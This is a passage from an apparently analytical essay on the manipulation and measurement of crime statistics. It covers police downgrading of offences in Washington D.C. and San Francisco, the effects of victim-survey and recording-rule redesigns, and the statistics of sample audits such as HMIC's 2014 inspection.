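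The explanation about uncertainty is weaker. An officer who has just met a confused victim may not know what happened, but by the time a hospital has examined her and a witness has spoken to police, a reviewer ought to know enough to choose a criminal code. The department would not say what criteria warrant the label. San Francisco Police Department's *Sexual Assaults* (2026), an order in force since 28 January 2026, defines sexual assault broadly, as any crime or attempted crime of a sexual nature. Indecent exposure would seem to fit, so even some of Lew's milder examples may belong under a different label. However, the order deals with how officers respond to reports and investigate them, and it came into force two years after the woman went to hospital.

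None of this shows that anyone used the label intending to lower the rape figure. The published accounts of the investigation contain no instruction from a commander and no sign that officers switched to the label when they risked missing a target. Schultz said that officers had used it fairly consistently since 2003. The Standard's figures imply that use rose from about 130 times a year to about 180 recently, but the recent figure comes from the phrase "roughly every other day", which is too imprecise to support much.

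A label like this may last for two decades without anyone planning it, because it saves officers trouble and improves, or at least doesn't worsen, the figures politicians judge them by. Showing measurement tampering would require evidence that a person or organisation chose or kept the label for its effect on the count. The Standard's evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that police filed at least some reports of sexual assault under a heading that kept them out of the national rape figures.

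### When the form has no box

In the same week the Standard reported a second gap in the city's figures, this one caused by the form. A 2018 California law requires police to send the state a monthly count of domestic violence cases that involve strangulation. Legislators wanted the numbers because non-fatal strangulation is one of the strongest signs that an abuser will later kill. In KALW's *San Francisco police failed to report cases of strangulation to the state* (2026), the Standard's Jennifer Wadsworth describes finding zero cases for San Francisco in the state database month after month, apart from one month with six. The entry for October 2022 was zero, although someone had strangled her that month and she had reported it.

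San Francisco police said they began counting strangulation cases in 2025 and identified 134 that year. Only six reached the state database. Lew told the city's Police Commission that officers had been responding to and investigating strangulations all along, but nobody had been tallying them properly. The remedy is a checkbox, which many other police departments in the area have had for years.

If officers describe strangulation only in the narrative, somebody has to read every domestic violence report to count the cases. A computer can count them if the form has a box to tick, but a busy officer will skip the box if it is optional. The default value also matters. The state database displayed zeros where it should have displayed "not counted", so a reader could think there had been no cases, a mistake hardly anyone would have made if the field had been blank.

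There is little sign of an optimiser here. Nobody judged the department by its strangulation figure, and the count stayed near zero because nobody cared enough to produce it. Even so, this lowered the published number more than most deliberate downgrading could.

### Changing the questions in a victim survey

We can't tell from the strangulation figures exactly how much difference the form made, because nobody counted the earlier years by both methods. The best measurement of such an effect comes from the US National Crime Victimization Survey, whose managers spent more than a decade planning a new design and then ran it alongside the old one.

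Interviewers in this survey first ask screening questions to help respondents recall incidents, then complete a detailed report on each one. If the screening questions don't bring an incident to mind, it never enters the data. The old questions were brief, and none asked directly about rape. The new ones gave respondents many more cues, such as possible locations, kinds of weapon and people they knew, and asked directly about sexual attacks. Cantor and Lynch (2005), in *Exploring the Effects of Changes in Design on the Analytical Uses*, put the revised screening interview first among three changes that were supposed to make the estimates more complete. The survey also changed how it merged repeated crimes. Under the old design, three or more similar incidents that a victim couldn't tell apart became a "series", which the annual estimates left out. The new design raised the minimum to six,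 so the estimates left out fewer incidents for this reason.

The two designs overlapped from January 1992 to June 1993, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *The Effects of the Redesign on Victimization Estimates*. During those 18 months, interviewers used the old method with half the sample and the new method with the other half. Both halves faced the same amount of crime over the same period, so any difference between their answers beyond chance must come from the method. A before-and-after comparison would have mixed the effect of the new questions with any real change in crime between the two years.

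*Effects of the Redesign on Victimization Estimates* (Kindermann, Lynch and Cantor, 1997) reports that the rate of violent crime was about 50% higher with the new method than with the old one. The estimate for rape was more than two and a half times as high. Estimates rose by over half for assault, about a quarter for theft and about a fifth for burglary. There was no statistically reliable difference for robbery or car theft.

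These differences make sense. Someone whose car was stolen doesn't need a list of examples to remember it. Someone whose brother-in-law punched him at a party may not think of it as a crime until an interviewer asks about attacks by people he knows, and a rape victim may say nothing to an interviewer who never mentions the subject. The changes were made together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The rape estimate is also less precise than the others because it rests on few cases.

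An overlap also lets statisticians join the old series to the new one. Let *k* be the new method's rate divided by the old method's rate over the same months. Suppose the old method gave 30 violent crimes per 1,000 people in one year, and the new method gives 42 a few years later. That looks like a 40% rise. But if *k* is 1.5, the earlier figure corresponds to 45 under the new method, and violent crime has fallen by about 7%. A single *k* can mislead if the change of method affects groups of people differently, so Cantor and Lynch then examined population subgroups.

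The count also depends on who asks the questions. According to slides by the Bureau of Justice Statistics (2018), the survey moved into new, mostly rural areas in 2006 and hired new interviewers there. Violent crime rates in the new areas were 33% higher than in the areas they replaced. This is weaker evidence than the 1992 comparison because the places also differed, although one wouldn't normally expect rural areas to be more violent. In 2011, interviewers who had just taken a refresher course found more crimes per person than colleagues who had not yet taken it. Households also report more incidents in their first interview than in later ones, partly because they include crimes from before the six months that the survey covers.

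The Bureau of Justice Statistics has since redesigned the survey again and repeated the split. In 2024, about half of the households answered the existing questionnaire and half the new one. The Bureau's *NCVS Redesign 2025 Supporting Statement A* (2024) describes this split as a basis for deciding whether the old figures need adjusting. The official estimates for 2024 use only the older questionnaire, so they remain comparable with 2023.

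### Changing the rules for police records

Police forces rarely run two sets of rules at once, so estimates of how a new rule changes recorded crime are rougher. England and Wales introduced the National Crime Recording Standard in April 2002. Until then, some forces recorded a crime when a victim reported one, while others waited until officers were satisfied that the evidence supported the report. The Standard required all forces to start from the victim's account, as they still must, which raised *r* in the forces that had waited for evidence.

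Recorded crime rose by 7% in the first year. Home Office statisticians estimated that the Standard had added about 10%, so without it recorded crime would have fallen by roughly 3%. They estimated that it added about 23% to recorded violence against the person. In reports of violence, the police often have only one person's word against another's, so a rule about whether to believe the victim affects those counts more than it affects counts of stolen cars. The estimates depend on assumptions about what would have happened without the Standard, but the victim survey supports them because it showed no comparable rise in crime that year.

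American police have been moving to the FBI's National Incident-Based Reporting System. Under the older summary system, the rules generally required a department to count only the most serious offence in an incident. If a man broke into a house and robbed the owner, the department counted the robbery but not the burglary. The newer system accepts up to ten offences for each incident, so a city that switches can expect its figures to rise even if the amount of crime stays the same.

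Baltimore switched to NIBRS on 1 January 2025, and its police department warned that crime would appear higher as a result, but the effect may be smaller than people suppose. Rantala and Edwards (2000), in *Effects of NIBRS on Crime Statistics*, compared the old and new ways of counting using data from the same agencies and years, and found that NIBRS gave totals only about 2% higher on average. Violent offences rose by around 1%, and larceny and car theft by 3% to 5%. This pattern is expected because the old rule mostly discarded the lesser offences. A city that blames a 15% rise in robbery on the new system should also be able to show the robbery count under the old rule, since it has the data for both.

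Baltimore also shows that a correction isn't necessarily disinterested just because it raises the crime count. Martin O'Malley had accused the city's previous mayor of making crime look lower than it was. After winning the mayoral election in 1999, he commissioned an audit, which found that police had often downgraded violent crimes and which added thousands of felonies to that year's total, according to mikethunderphillips. The audit may have been entirely right, but it also gave the new mayor a higher starting point, which would make any later fall look larger.

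### The same changes in reverse

The reforms of 1992 and 2002 were open attempts to count crime better, and they increased the count. They are useful for thinking about tampering because they are among the few cases in which someone has estimated how far a form or rule can move a figure while *H* stays the same. If a reform multiplies the count by *k*, undoing it should lower the count by a share of

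1 − 1/*k*.

Going back to the old survey questions would cut measured violent crime by about a third. Abandoning the 2002 recording standard would cut recorded crime by about 9% and recorded violence by about 19%, without any extra policing. These falls might be smaller at first, because officers who have learned to believe victims may go on doing so for a while.

An open reversal would attract criticism, but one could be hidden in a software update. In a hypothetical city, people report street robberies on a web page that includes the required question "Did the person use or threaten force?" Someone makes the question optional and sets the default answer to "no". If 15% of robbery victims skip it, 15% of reported robberies are recorded as thefts. The same update adds ten required fields, such as the serial number of the phone. If 2% of people give up at each field, the share who finish is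 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Together, the two changes leave 0.82 × 0.85, or about 70%, of the robberies that would have appeared before. Both *q* and *c* have fallen, and the city can announce a 30% drop in robberies reported online.

The percentages are invented, but both steps are common in web forms, and each has an innocent justification. Fewer compulsory questions are easier on victims, and a serial number helps police trace a phone. The designer may not have wanted to record fewer robberies. Someone who tried several versions of the page and kept the one with the fewest recorded robberies would end up with a similar form without understanding why it lowered the count.

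No officer in this example has altered a file or refused a report, and an auditor who compares each record with its form will find that they agree. The only sign of the changed default is that, from the day of the update, recorded thefts rise by as much as recorded robberies fall. The additional fields don't produce even that sign, because people who gave up on the form are counted in neither category. They appear only in a log of forms started but never submitted, if the software keeps one.

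## Detection by colleagues, inspectors and investigators

People who handled a case may know that its crime record is false even when it looks sound on paper. The patrol officer heard what the victim said, the dispatcher took the call, and the district commander may have been on the phone when a superior chose which offence to record. Much of what the public knows about false crime records comes from these people and from the investigators who later questioned them.

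In 2025 and 2026, federal prosecutors, a congressional committee, police internal affairs and the city's inspector general all investigated how the Metropolitan Police Department in Washington, D.C., recorded crime. Most of the argument was about the department's daily crime report, a public count of nine types of offence. These were the headline categories for commanders, and the report excluded any other offence, however serious.

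### What a colleague can see

In October and November 2025, congressional staff interviewed the commanders of Washington's seven police districts and one suspended commander. The House Oversight Committee majority staff's account, *Leadership Breakdown* (2025), identifies the commanders only by letter.

Commander B described taking over a district and seeing a call come in as a burglary, then finding it in the watch commander's report as an unlawful entry and a theft. When B read the officer's narrative, it would describe someone who had come home to an open door and a television missing from the wall, which is a burglary. B conceded that the two lesser codes were technically accurate, but they kept the incident out of the burglary figure. B could detect this by comparing the call, the codes and the narrative, while a reader of the published table would have seen only that burglaries were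 down.

Commander A described a case in which somebody fired a gun without hitting anyone. A reported it to a superior as an assault with a dangerous weapon, a headline offence. The superior rang an executive assistant chief, then rang A back and suggested "endangerment with a firearm", which is not a headline offence. A asked whether this was a question or an order, and learned that the executive assistant chief had decided. According to A, the chief required these conversations before anyone classified the offence. The first computer entry would then already carry the lesser code, so a later search for altered records would find nothing.

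The lesser code may have been correct. Endangerment with a firearm covers recklessly firing a gun without hitting anyone, so the right code might depend on whether the gunman was aiming at somebody. A's story is stronger evidence about who chose the code than about whether it was wrong.

Colleagues also know what happens to people who report bad numbers. Under Pamela Smith, who ran the department for about two years, commanders attended crime briefings twice a week in person and three more times by video. Commander E recalled Smith calling E to the front after a spree of about 13 robberies and asking how E could have let them happen. Commander D agreed that people feared a transfer if their numbers went up. B remembered a commander who couldn't explain why Smith hadn't heard sooner about a fight at a school. Smith said she would rather he made something up, and the next day the department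 moved him to supervise dispatchers.

These accounts are stronger evidence of pressure than of its purpose. A chief who demands fewer robberies may simply want fewer people to be robbed. E thought a rise in the nine published offences upset Smith more than a rise in others, which suggests that she cared about the figure, but several of the nine are also among the most serious crimes, which could also explain her reaction. Pressure to reduce crime can sound the same in a briefing as pressure to reduce *M*. A witness can tell them apart most easily when a superior starts suggesting which codes to use.

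### From a lawsuit to a suspension

Complaints about Washington's figures began before Smith became chief. Charlotte Djossou, a police sergeant, sued the department's leaders in 2020, alleging that they misclassified offences to lower the crime statistics. FactCheck.org's *Assessing Claims About the Reliability of D.C. Crime Data* (2025) reports that the parties settled out of court in August 2025. The settlement doesn't establish whether her allegations were true.

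In May 2025 the department put Michael Pulliam, commander of the 3rd District, on leave over questionable changes to crime data. Fox 5 DC's *House Oversight Committee report raises allegations about MPD crime data* reports that he denied the allegations and later sued the department for retaliation. The police union's chairman, Gregg Pemberton, said the practice went well beyond Pulliam. He claimed that whenever a victim reported a felony, a lieutenant or captain would "inevitably" turn up and tell the officers to write a report for something less serious. That is surely an exaggeration, since the daily report kept listing serious offences. Pemberton also accepted that crime might have fallen and disputed only the size of the drop.

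Jeff Asher, an analyst who compiles crime data from police forces across the United States, doubted that one district commander could account for under-reporting across the city. Robberies in the public data had fallen fairly evenly across all districts, so if downgrading explained the fall, commanders in other districts must have been doing it too.

In August 2025 President Trump took temporary control of the police department and cited Pulliam's suspension as a reason to distrust its figures. After that, people could use any finding about the records to argue over whether the takeover was justified.

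### The prosecutors and the committee

Jeanine Pirro, Trump's appointee as US Attorney for the District of Columbia, opened her inquiry that month. Her staff reviewed nearly 6,000 police reports and interviewed more than 50 witnesses, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025). She concluded that officers had misclassified a "significant number" of reports, making crime look lower than it was, but she brought no charges.

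This was the broadest reading of files that any outside body attempted, but unfortunately its conclusion is vague. A leaked draft of 10 December 2025 attributed a "culture of coercive fear" to Smith, according to Fox 5 DC's *MPD crime data reportedly skewed amid 'culture of coercive fear'*, although witnesses also said that deliberate downgrading went back years. According to the draft, prosecutors found six cases that police had wrongly recorded as endangerment with a firearm, none of which should have been recorded as assault with a dangerous weapon. They also found ten aggravated assaults that should have been recorded as assault with a dangerous weapon. These counts come from a footnote in the House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025). The Democrats had every reason to choose small counts, and these don't cover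 thefts or burglaries. Still, the counts suggest that downgrading to endangerment with a firearm, the most discussed kind in Washington, was not the most common.

The House Oversight Committee's majority published its own findings four days after the date on the draft. Based on the eight interviews, it concluded that Smith had pressed commanders to lower classifications so that offences would drop out of the daily report. The committee's press release, *Oversight Committee Releases Bombshell Report* (2025), added that she had "at times directed" them to manipulate the data. The testimony in the report is weaker than this claim. Commander A's order came from an executive assistant chief through another superior, and no commander quoted in the report describes receiving such an order from Smith herself.

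Washington's mayor, Muriel Bowser, objected that the committee had interviewed neither Smith nor any assistant chief. She also found that two officials had supplied 20 of the 22 long quotations complaining about Smith's management.

The committee's Democrats replied within a week, using the same interviews. A reader who compares the two reports finds the same people giving what look like opposite accounts:

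| Commander | In the majority's report | In the Democrats' report |
|---|---|---|
| A | Felt constant pressure towards offences outside the daily report | Crime was nowhere near its 2023 level, and a changed classification is not necessarily alarming |
| B | Saw burglaries coded as unlawful entry and theft | Hiding crimes would lead the chief to move resources out of the district |
| D | Commanders feared a transfer if numbers rose | Had not experienced pressure to choose lesser offences |
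| F | Felt treated as though F had committed the crimes | Had felt no indirect pressure to use the newer, intermediate offences |

Most of these statements are compatible. A commander can feel bullied about robberies without anyone asking for a false code, and crime can fall in a city even when some burglaries are missing from the count. But some of the Democrats' conclusions go too far. They wrote that no commander supported the claim of intentional downgrading, yet Commander A had told the committee that the department's direction on the firearm offence was inappropriate. Either side could have made its selection easier to judge by publishing the transcripts, which the majority had kept private.

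The Democrats had a better argument about the new offences. The D.C. Council had recently created several intermediate crimes, including endangerment with a firearm, and the majority treated their growing use as a way of hiding serious assaults. Commander D thought that police would previously have recorded most of the firearm cases as unlawful discharge, a lesser crime. If so, officers were often using the new category to record an incident as more serious than before, and its growth is a poor measure of how many assaults were hidden.

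B's remark about resources also has merit, because a district that under-reports crime risks losing patrols. But a commander who expects to lose the job next week may not worry much about losing patrols later in the year.

### The police investigate their own commanders

Jeffery Carroll, who became interim chief when Smith left, said that the US Attorney's Office had referred the matter to the police department's internal affairs bureau, according to Fox News' *Yearly homicide rate in DC plummets under Trump crime crackdown*. The bureau finished in the spring of 2026, having produced 554 pages. The department has not released them, in keeping with its policy on disciplinary records, and the House Oversight Committee (2026) demanded them in an April letter to Carroll. The publicly known details come from journalists who obtained copies.

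Internal investigators could link particular changes to particular people, which the committee had not done. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Pulliam had reclassified 157 offences while he ran the 3rd District, and that Captain George Donigian had moved 360 theft reports to "taking property without right", an offence not included in the daily report.

Pulliam said he had changed the classifications to make them accurate. Donigian admitted that he had labelled crimes as less serious than they were, and blamed "extreme pressure and maltreatment" from senior officers at the briefings. We can't tell which explanation is right from the number of changed records, because a conscientious commander who inherits careless officers may also change 157 codes. Somebody would have to read the 157 narratives and check whether the corrections made some crimes more serious as well as others less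 serious. Donigian's admission supplies the motive, although anyone in his position has a reason to blame his superiors.

A lieutenant told the investigators that "everyone knew" the 7th District was manipulating its crime statistics under LaShay Makal, who later became an assistant chief. The claim is a useful lead but weak proof, since a belief shared across a police station may have started with one person who had a grievance. The investigators separately found that the district often misclassified burglaries and assaults with a dangerous weapon, which is hard to reconcile with the low assault counts in the prosecutors' draft. The two inquiries may have looked at different files or applied different standards.

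NOTUS's *Inspection Finds 'Systemic Breakdown' in D.C Police's Crime Reporting* reports that the internal inquiry concluded Smith's treatment of subordinates had a "drastic and negative effect" on the department, but did not find that she had personally ordered anyone to misclassify a crime. She did not speak to the investigators. In public, she has repeatedly denied manipulating figures or supporting anyone who did.

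The inquiry linked 19 officers to misconduct, and the department proposed to dismiss 13 of them. Disciplinary proceedings were still under way in late July 2026. By then, two of the 13 had left the department and 11 remained on leave, according to the Associated Press.

### An inspection of the controls

Bowser wanted a less partisan opinion, and in December 2025 she asked the city's inspector general for one. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026) examines whether the department had procedures that would have caught a wrong classification, whatever the reason. The office decided not to repeat the others' work. Its inspectors conducted 30 voluntary interviews, rode with patrol officers, read the department's orders and examined a sample of reports that supervisors had rejected. The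 records they reviewed covered 2015 to 2025.

The inspectors found a "prolonged, systemic breakdown" of controls. They did not set out to test the crime totals or to establish what happened in any particular incident, so this finding does not show that the totals were wrong. They also made no finding that anyone had falsified records on purpose. Some interviewees described supervisors steering classifications towards the trend they expected or wanted, but the inspectors reported this as an observation about the department's culture and did not check it case by case.

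The inspector general's narrower question made it easier for Carroll to agree. He accepted all five recommendations, with one reservation about emergency calls, but could not easily have accepted the House majority's account of his predecessor.

### Crime can fall while police downgrade it

Crime can fall in the same year that police alter the figures, though the public argument often assumed that only one of these had happened. Suppose a city has 1,000 serious assaults one year and police classify 90% of them correctly, so the published figure is 900. The next year there are 800, but commanders are under more pressure and police classify only 75% correctly, so the published figure is 600. The city announces a fall of 33% when the real fall was 20%.

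Some of the evidence that crime really fell in Washington comes from records that patrol commanders have little power over. Homicides, which are hard to reclassify, fell by 32% in 2024 and had dropped by another 31% by mid-December 2025, from 181 to 125. Bowser also cited hospital data showing 33% fewer firearm injuries in the first ten months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024. The commanders who complained most about Smith agreed that the streets had become safer since 2023. None of this is much evidence about burglary or theft, which seldom put anyone in hospital.

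In August 2025, Asher thought that the murder figures were very reliable but that the department's public data probably overstated the overall decline. The later inquiries fit that view fairly well, though none has established how large the overstatement was.

The effect of downgrading on the crime trend depends on when it started. If police in the example had put 75% of assaults in the right category in both years, the recorded number would have fallen 20%, from 750 to 600. That trend would have been correct even though both totals were too low. Witnesses told prosecutors that downgrading in Washington had gone on for years. To the extent that it was steady, it would have hidden crimes without creating a false decline. Smith's briefings could have exaggerated the decline only by making the practice more common.

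Pirro said that because crime had been higher than the figures showed, Trump had reduced it by even more than people thought. This follows only if the records became more accurate after he took over. If police downgraded the same share of crimes before and after, the real percentage fall is the same as the recorded one.

By May 2026, killings in Washington were down 36% on the previous year and robberies were down 26%, while recorded assaults with a dangerous weapon were up 37%. The rise in assaults could have happened because officers no longer dared to record them as lesser offences. But if prosecutors really found only ten such assaults under another heading, classifying them correctly would add few to the count, and some of the increase may be real.

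### Tapes and surveys in New York

Washington's briefings developed from CompStat, which New York's police introduced in the early 1990s and Washington's police began to copy in 2002. CompStat's designers wanted accurate and timely information about crime, rapid deployment, effective tactics and constant follow-up. At CompStat meetings, senior officers questioned precinct commanders in front of colleagues about their latest figures.

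Adrian Schoolcraft, an officer in Brooklyn's 81st Precinct, secretly recorded roll calls and conversations there in 2008 and 2009. On the tapes, supervisors discouraged officers from taking certain reports, including robbery reports from victims who would not come to the station to speak to detectives. In October 2009 he reported his concerns to the department's auditors. A few weeks later he left a shift early, and police officers went to his home and had him taken to a hospital, which held him in a psychiatric ward for six days. The *Village Voice* published the recordings in 2010. Two years later it obtained an internal police report that largely supported his claims about the precinct's records, and in 2015 the city settled his lawsuit for $600,000.

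A recording preserves the exact words of an instruction, so nobody has to rely on a witness's memory or honesty. But Schoolcraft's recordings covered only one precinct. In 2008, the criminologists John Eterno, a retired New York police captain, and Eli Silverman surveyed retired officers ranked captain and above to find out how common the practice was. More than 100 said they knew of ethically improper changes to crime reports. Some described looking up a lower price for stolen goods to bring a theft below the felony threshold, much as Washington's police had done four decades earlier by valuing goods at $49.

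Retired officers who answer anonymously have little to fear, so they are more candid than serving officers, but they can also repeat gossip at little risk. Several may have had the same incident in mind, and the number of officers who knew of changes doesn't show how many reports were changed. The department disputed the survey, citing its own audits, which had found errors in only a small share of files, and outside research that also indicated crime in the city had fallen.

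After the disclosures, the police commissioner, Raymond Kelly, appointed a committee of former federal prosecutors to examine those audits. In April 2013, David Kelley and Sharon McCarthy reported for the committee that misclassification might have an appreciable effect on some reported crime rates. That weakens the department's reply, because even a few errors can shift a rate if most of them lower it. The finding doesn't make New York's long decline in crime an illusion, because killings had fallen too, as in Washington.

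### Who can speak, and who checks

Schoolcraft's treatment would make most officers hesitate to come forward, so detection by colleagues depends on giving them a safe way to report. In Washington, the inspector general's interviewees said there was no reliable way to report wrongdoing anonymously and without fear of reprisal. The officers who knew most therefore had to choose between silence, a lawsuit, the union and the press, and the department lost the chance to correct bad records early.

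The House majority kept the commanders anonymous to protect them from retaliation. Anonymity may be why they spoke so freely, but it also leaves readers unable to judge whether Commander A had a grudge. An inspector who knows a witness's identity and can check the story against the files can partly solve this problem, provided the witness trusts the inspector.

Insiders come forward irregularly, so a department also needs someone who routinely reads reports. Washington used to have a Staff Review Unit, whose civilians and limited-duty police officers compared each report's narrative with its classification. The unit was outside the patrol chain of command, and one of its officials made the final decision when reviewers and patrol officers disagreed, much as a crime registrar does in an English police force. The department disbanded the unit around 2013, during a change of computer systems,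 and did not replace it. Under orders from 2003 and 2012, disputes were still supposed to go to the unit more than a decade after it was disbanded.

Checking then fell to sergeants, lieutenants and district commanders, who had little time for it. Smith also questioned the commanders about the totals, so they would probably notice a wrong code that made their district look worse more readily than one that made it look better. Even honest supervisors could produce one-sided corrections by checking unfavourable reports more closely.

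Under Smith, the department had a kind of central review. According to the commanders in the House report, senior officers wanted to hear about offences that would affect the daily report before anyone entered them in the system. But those senior officers also wanted lower figures, so their review could make the records less accurate. As a remedy, the department has chosen to create an Office of Data Integrity and Analytics, which it expects to have fully running by the start of 2027. The office will be independent of the districts but will sit within the executive office of the chief of police, so it offers less protection if a future chief wants a lower number. The department's Risk Management Division, which is also internal, will audit the process every year.

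A reviewer also needs the power to send a report back. The old unit could reject a report, and the officer then had to correct it. A department that tallied its returned reports could see, for example, that one station kept under-classifying burglaries, but Washington's police kept no such tally. In a sample of 107 reports that supervisors had rejected between 2021 and 2025, the inspectors found 13 with no note explaining why. Another 66 had gone back because the narrative was blank or inadequate or because other required information was missing. The records system, Mark43, had let officers submit them anyway. Without a narrative, a reviewer can't check whether the code fits the incident. Since the sample contained only rejected reports, it can't show how many others with thin narratives were approved.

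Mark43 allowed authorised users to change a report, including its classification, after a supervisor had approved it. They did not need a second person's approval, and the officer who wrote the report was not notified. A patrol officer could therefore file a robbery report and never learn that it had been reclassified. Some edits are innocent, such as fixing a field to meet federal reporting rules, but the same permission could be used to lower the robbery count.

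Mark43 logged who opened and edited reports, although some press coverage suggested that these edits went unrecorded. But no unit had the job of regularly reading the logs. The department also had no document specifying which permissions each role should have, so a reader of the log would have struggled to tell a proper edit from an improper one. A simple safeguard would have been an alert whenever someone moved an offence out of the nine published categories. If Donigian changed the 360 thefts after approval, he would have triggered the alert about once a day for a year.

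Even a complete log doesn't capture decisions people make before the first entry. In Commander A's shooting, the officers would have typed "endangerment with a firearm" once, and the log would contain only that ordinary entry. To find such a case without a witness, a reviewer has to start from a record that police commanders don't write, most obviously the emergency call. Reporters in San Francisco used dispatch codes this way to find sexual assault calls that had ended up under a vague label.

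Washington's police refused the inspector general only on this point. They argued that call-takers don't know the criminal code and sort calls only into broad types, so an officer's later classification will often differ. That is true, and treating every difference as an error would waste a lot of time, but the inspector general wanted periodic comparisons to find calls that produced no proper report at all. The office had an example from August 2025, when a police supervisor who believed that three calls concerned the same event told a dispatcher to record them under one number. The dispatcher queried this, and the calls turned out to concern three separate burglaries close to one another. Without the query, two of the burglaries would have been missing from the count.

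## Detection by re-checking a sample of records

A re-check audit draws its sample at random, so it also covers files that nobody had reason to suspect, whereas colleagues who come forward mostly describe the cases that bothered them.

### How a re-check audit works

The auditor first chooses a source for the sample, such as finished crime reports, the log of incidents or recordings of emergency calls. Police in Gwent, in south Wales, sample 100 occurrences every quarter. Gwent's elected police and crime commissioner (PCC), who oversees the force, says staff follow each one from the victim's call to the final outcome.

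A computer should then pick the records, so that each has a known chance of selection. Reading many files doesn't make up for not knowing how they were selected. For example, we can't estimate a citywide error rate from the nearly 6,000 reports that prosecutors reviewed in Washington unless we know how the prosecutors chose them.

Next, a reviewer classifies each incident under the same rules as the police, using the call and the officer's narrative but not the officer's code, because a reviewer who has seen the word "theft" may read the narrative looking for a theft. It helps to have a second reviewer classify some of the same files, since the rules leave room for judgement. If two trained reviewers disagree about 3% of files, an error rate of 4% is only weak evidence that the police recorded incidents wrongly.

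Finally, the auditor compares the two sets of codes. If 40 of 400 records are wrong, the estimated error rate *p* is 10%. The usual margin of error for a sample of *n* records is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9/400) ≈ 0.029,

or about 3 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 7% and 13%. If auditors drew many such samples, about 95% of the ranges they calculated would contain the true rate. The margin hardly depends on the size of the city, provided the sample is a small part of the records. Halving it takes four times as many files. At the same error rate, Gwent's quarterly 100 would give a margin of about 6 points.

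A sample of 400 records can estimate the error rate of a whole force and still miss one dishonest commander. In Washington, Captain Donigian moved 360 thefts into a category outside the daily report. If a city had 40,000 records and honest mistakes in 4% of them, the sample would contain about 16 honest errors and three or four of his changes. A total of 20 would not look unusual. Auditors would be much more likely to detect such changes if they took a separate sample from each category just outside the headline figure, where the changes would make up a larger share of the records.

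### Why finished reports are a poor place to start

Suppose victims report 1,000 robberies to the police. Officers open no file for 200 of them and record 40 of the other 800 as thefts. An audit of the 800 files finds 40 errors, a rate of 5%, but the auditor can't select the 200 robberies that have no file. In total, 240 robberies, or 24%, are missing from the robbery figure.

| Sample drawn from | Errors it can reveal | Incidents it misses |
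|---|---|---|
| Finished crime reports | Wrong codes, wrongly merged crimes | Anything the police did not record as a crime |
| Incident log | Also incidents that police closed without recording a crime | Calls that never reached the log, reports made in person |
| Recorded emergency calls | Also calls that staff logged wrongly or not at all | Reports made in person, crimes nobody reported |

Even a sample of calls misses crimes that people report in person. HMIC's *Crime-recording* (2014), a report by the inspectorate now called HMICFRS, describes an inspector who was standing beside a police station clerk when a woman came in to report the theft of her handbag, her phone and £40. The clerk told her that the police would not record a crime unless she could give the phone's serial number, which the rules did not require. No audit could have found this case if the inspector hadn't been there.

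### When the errors lean one way

An auditor cannot tell from the error rate whether anyone was trying to lower the count. If 30 of 60 errors raise the count and 30 lower it, the recording was careless but the total is about right. If 50 of the 60 lower it, the total is too low and carelessness alone seems a less likely explanation.

A simple test treats each error as a coin toss. With 60 errors, one would expect 30 to lower the count, with a standard deviation of √(60 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 3.87. The result is therefore

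*z* = (50 − 30)/3.87 ≈ 5.2

standard deviations above what one would expect. The probability of so lopsided a result by chance is less than one in a million.

This rules out the possibility that each error was equally likely to raise or lower the count, but honest errors needn't be evenly split. When HMIC planned its audit, it assumed that every 300 incidents opened under a crime code would contain about 200 crimes. Officers who misjudged one in ten of the crimes and one in ten of the other incidents would miss 20 crimes and wrongly record 10, so two-thirds of their errors would lower the count without anyone intending it. At that rate, 40 of the 60 errors would be expected to lower the count, and *z* falls from 5.2 to about 2.7. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, but the evidence against it is much weaker.

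Minor assaults usually outnumber serious ones, so officers who misclassified both kinds at the same rate would record too many serious assaults. Auditors therefore need to work out what pattern of errors honest mistakes would produce before they calculate anything.

Officers may also leave details out of a crime record to save work. At the end of a shift, an officer may omit the detail that would make a theft a robbery. This would lower the robbery count even in a force with no targets.

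Comparing districts can separate some of these explanations, because tired officers and awkward rules exist everywhere but a new target may apply only in some places. Suppose auditors check 1,000 reports from each of two districts before one of them gets a target, and another 1,000 from each afterwards. The share of reports that police wrongly left out of the headline figure rises from 6% to 12% in the district with the target, and from 6% to 7% in the other. Habits the districts share are unlikely to explain this 5-point difference in the increases, which has a margin of error of about 3 points. The auditors shouldn't know which district or year a file comes from.

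A difference like this would be good evidence that the target affected recording, provided nothing else changed in that district at the same time. It would not show that anyone ordered it, because one-sided checking by honest supervisors could produce the same difference.

### One crime in five

In 2014 HMIC audited all 43 territorial police forces in England and Wales. It first found that 92% of recorded crime, excluding fraud, came through control rooms or crime-recording centres, where reviewers could trace it. HMIC drew its sample from the 12 months to October 2013, before it announced the inspection, because people tend to work differently when they know someone is checking.

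Inspectors drew most of the sample from incident logs and selected incidents by opening code. If a caller reported a burglary and an officer closed the log as a "suspicious incident", a search by closing code would have missed it. Selecting by opening code still misses crimes that call-takers first logged as something else, but HMIC judged that this happened less often. It estimated from earlier data that about 3% of incidents logged as anti-social behaviour should have been recorded as crimes.

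Robbery and sexual offences each made up about 2% of recorded crime, so a proportionate sample of 6,000 crimes would have included about 120 of each. HMIC took more of the rarer offences and then gave each of those records less weight in the national average. This method, called disproportionate stratified sampling, allowed HMIC to report usable rates for individual offence types.

Auditors listened to the calls, which lasted from two minutes to more than 45, and decided which crimes the police should have recorded. An expert from outside the audit team reviewed the results, and forces could dispute them. A force has little reason to dispute a mistake in its favour, so these challenges may have slightly improved the forces' results, although HMIC made the final decision.

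The incident logs contained 6,081 crimes that police should have recorded, of which they had recorded 4,922. The crime-recording centres had recorded 783 of 799. After weighting, HMIC estimated that police recorded 81% of the crimes reported to them, plus or minus 2 points, so 19 crimes were missing for every 81 in the figures. With 3.5 million crimes recorded a year, about 820,000 a year were missing, or roughly 720,000 to 930,000 allowing for the margin of error. HMIC's own estimate was "over 800,000".

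Police recorded 89% of burglaries and 86% of criminal damage, but only 74% of sexual offences and 67% of violent crimes. The worst results came from separate computer systems that some specialist units used for cases involving vulnerable adults and children. Of 912 crimes in those files, police had recorded 500. HMIC did not include these cases in the national rate, so 81% may be too high.

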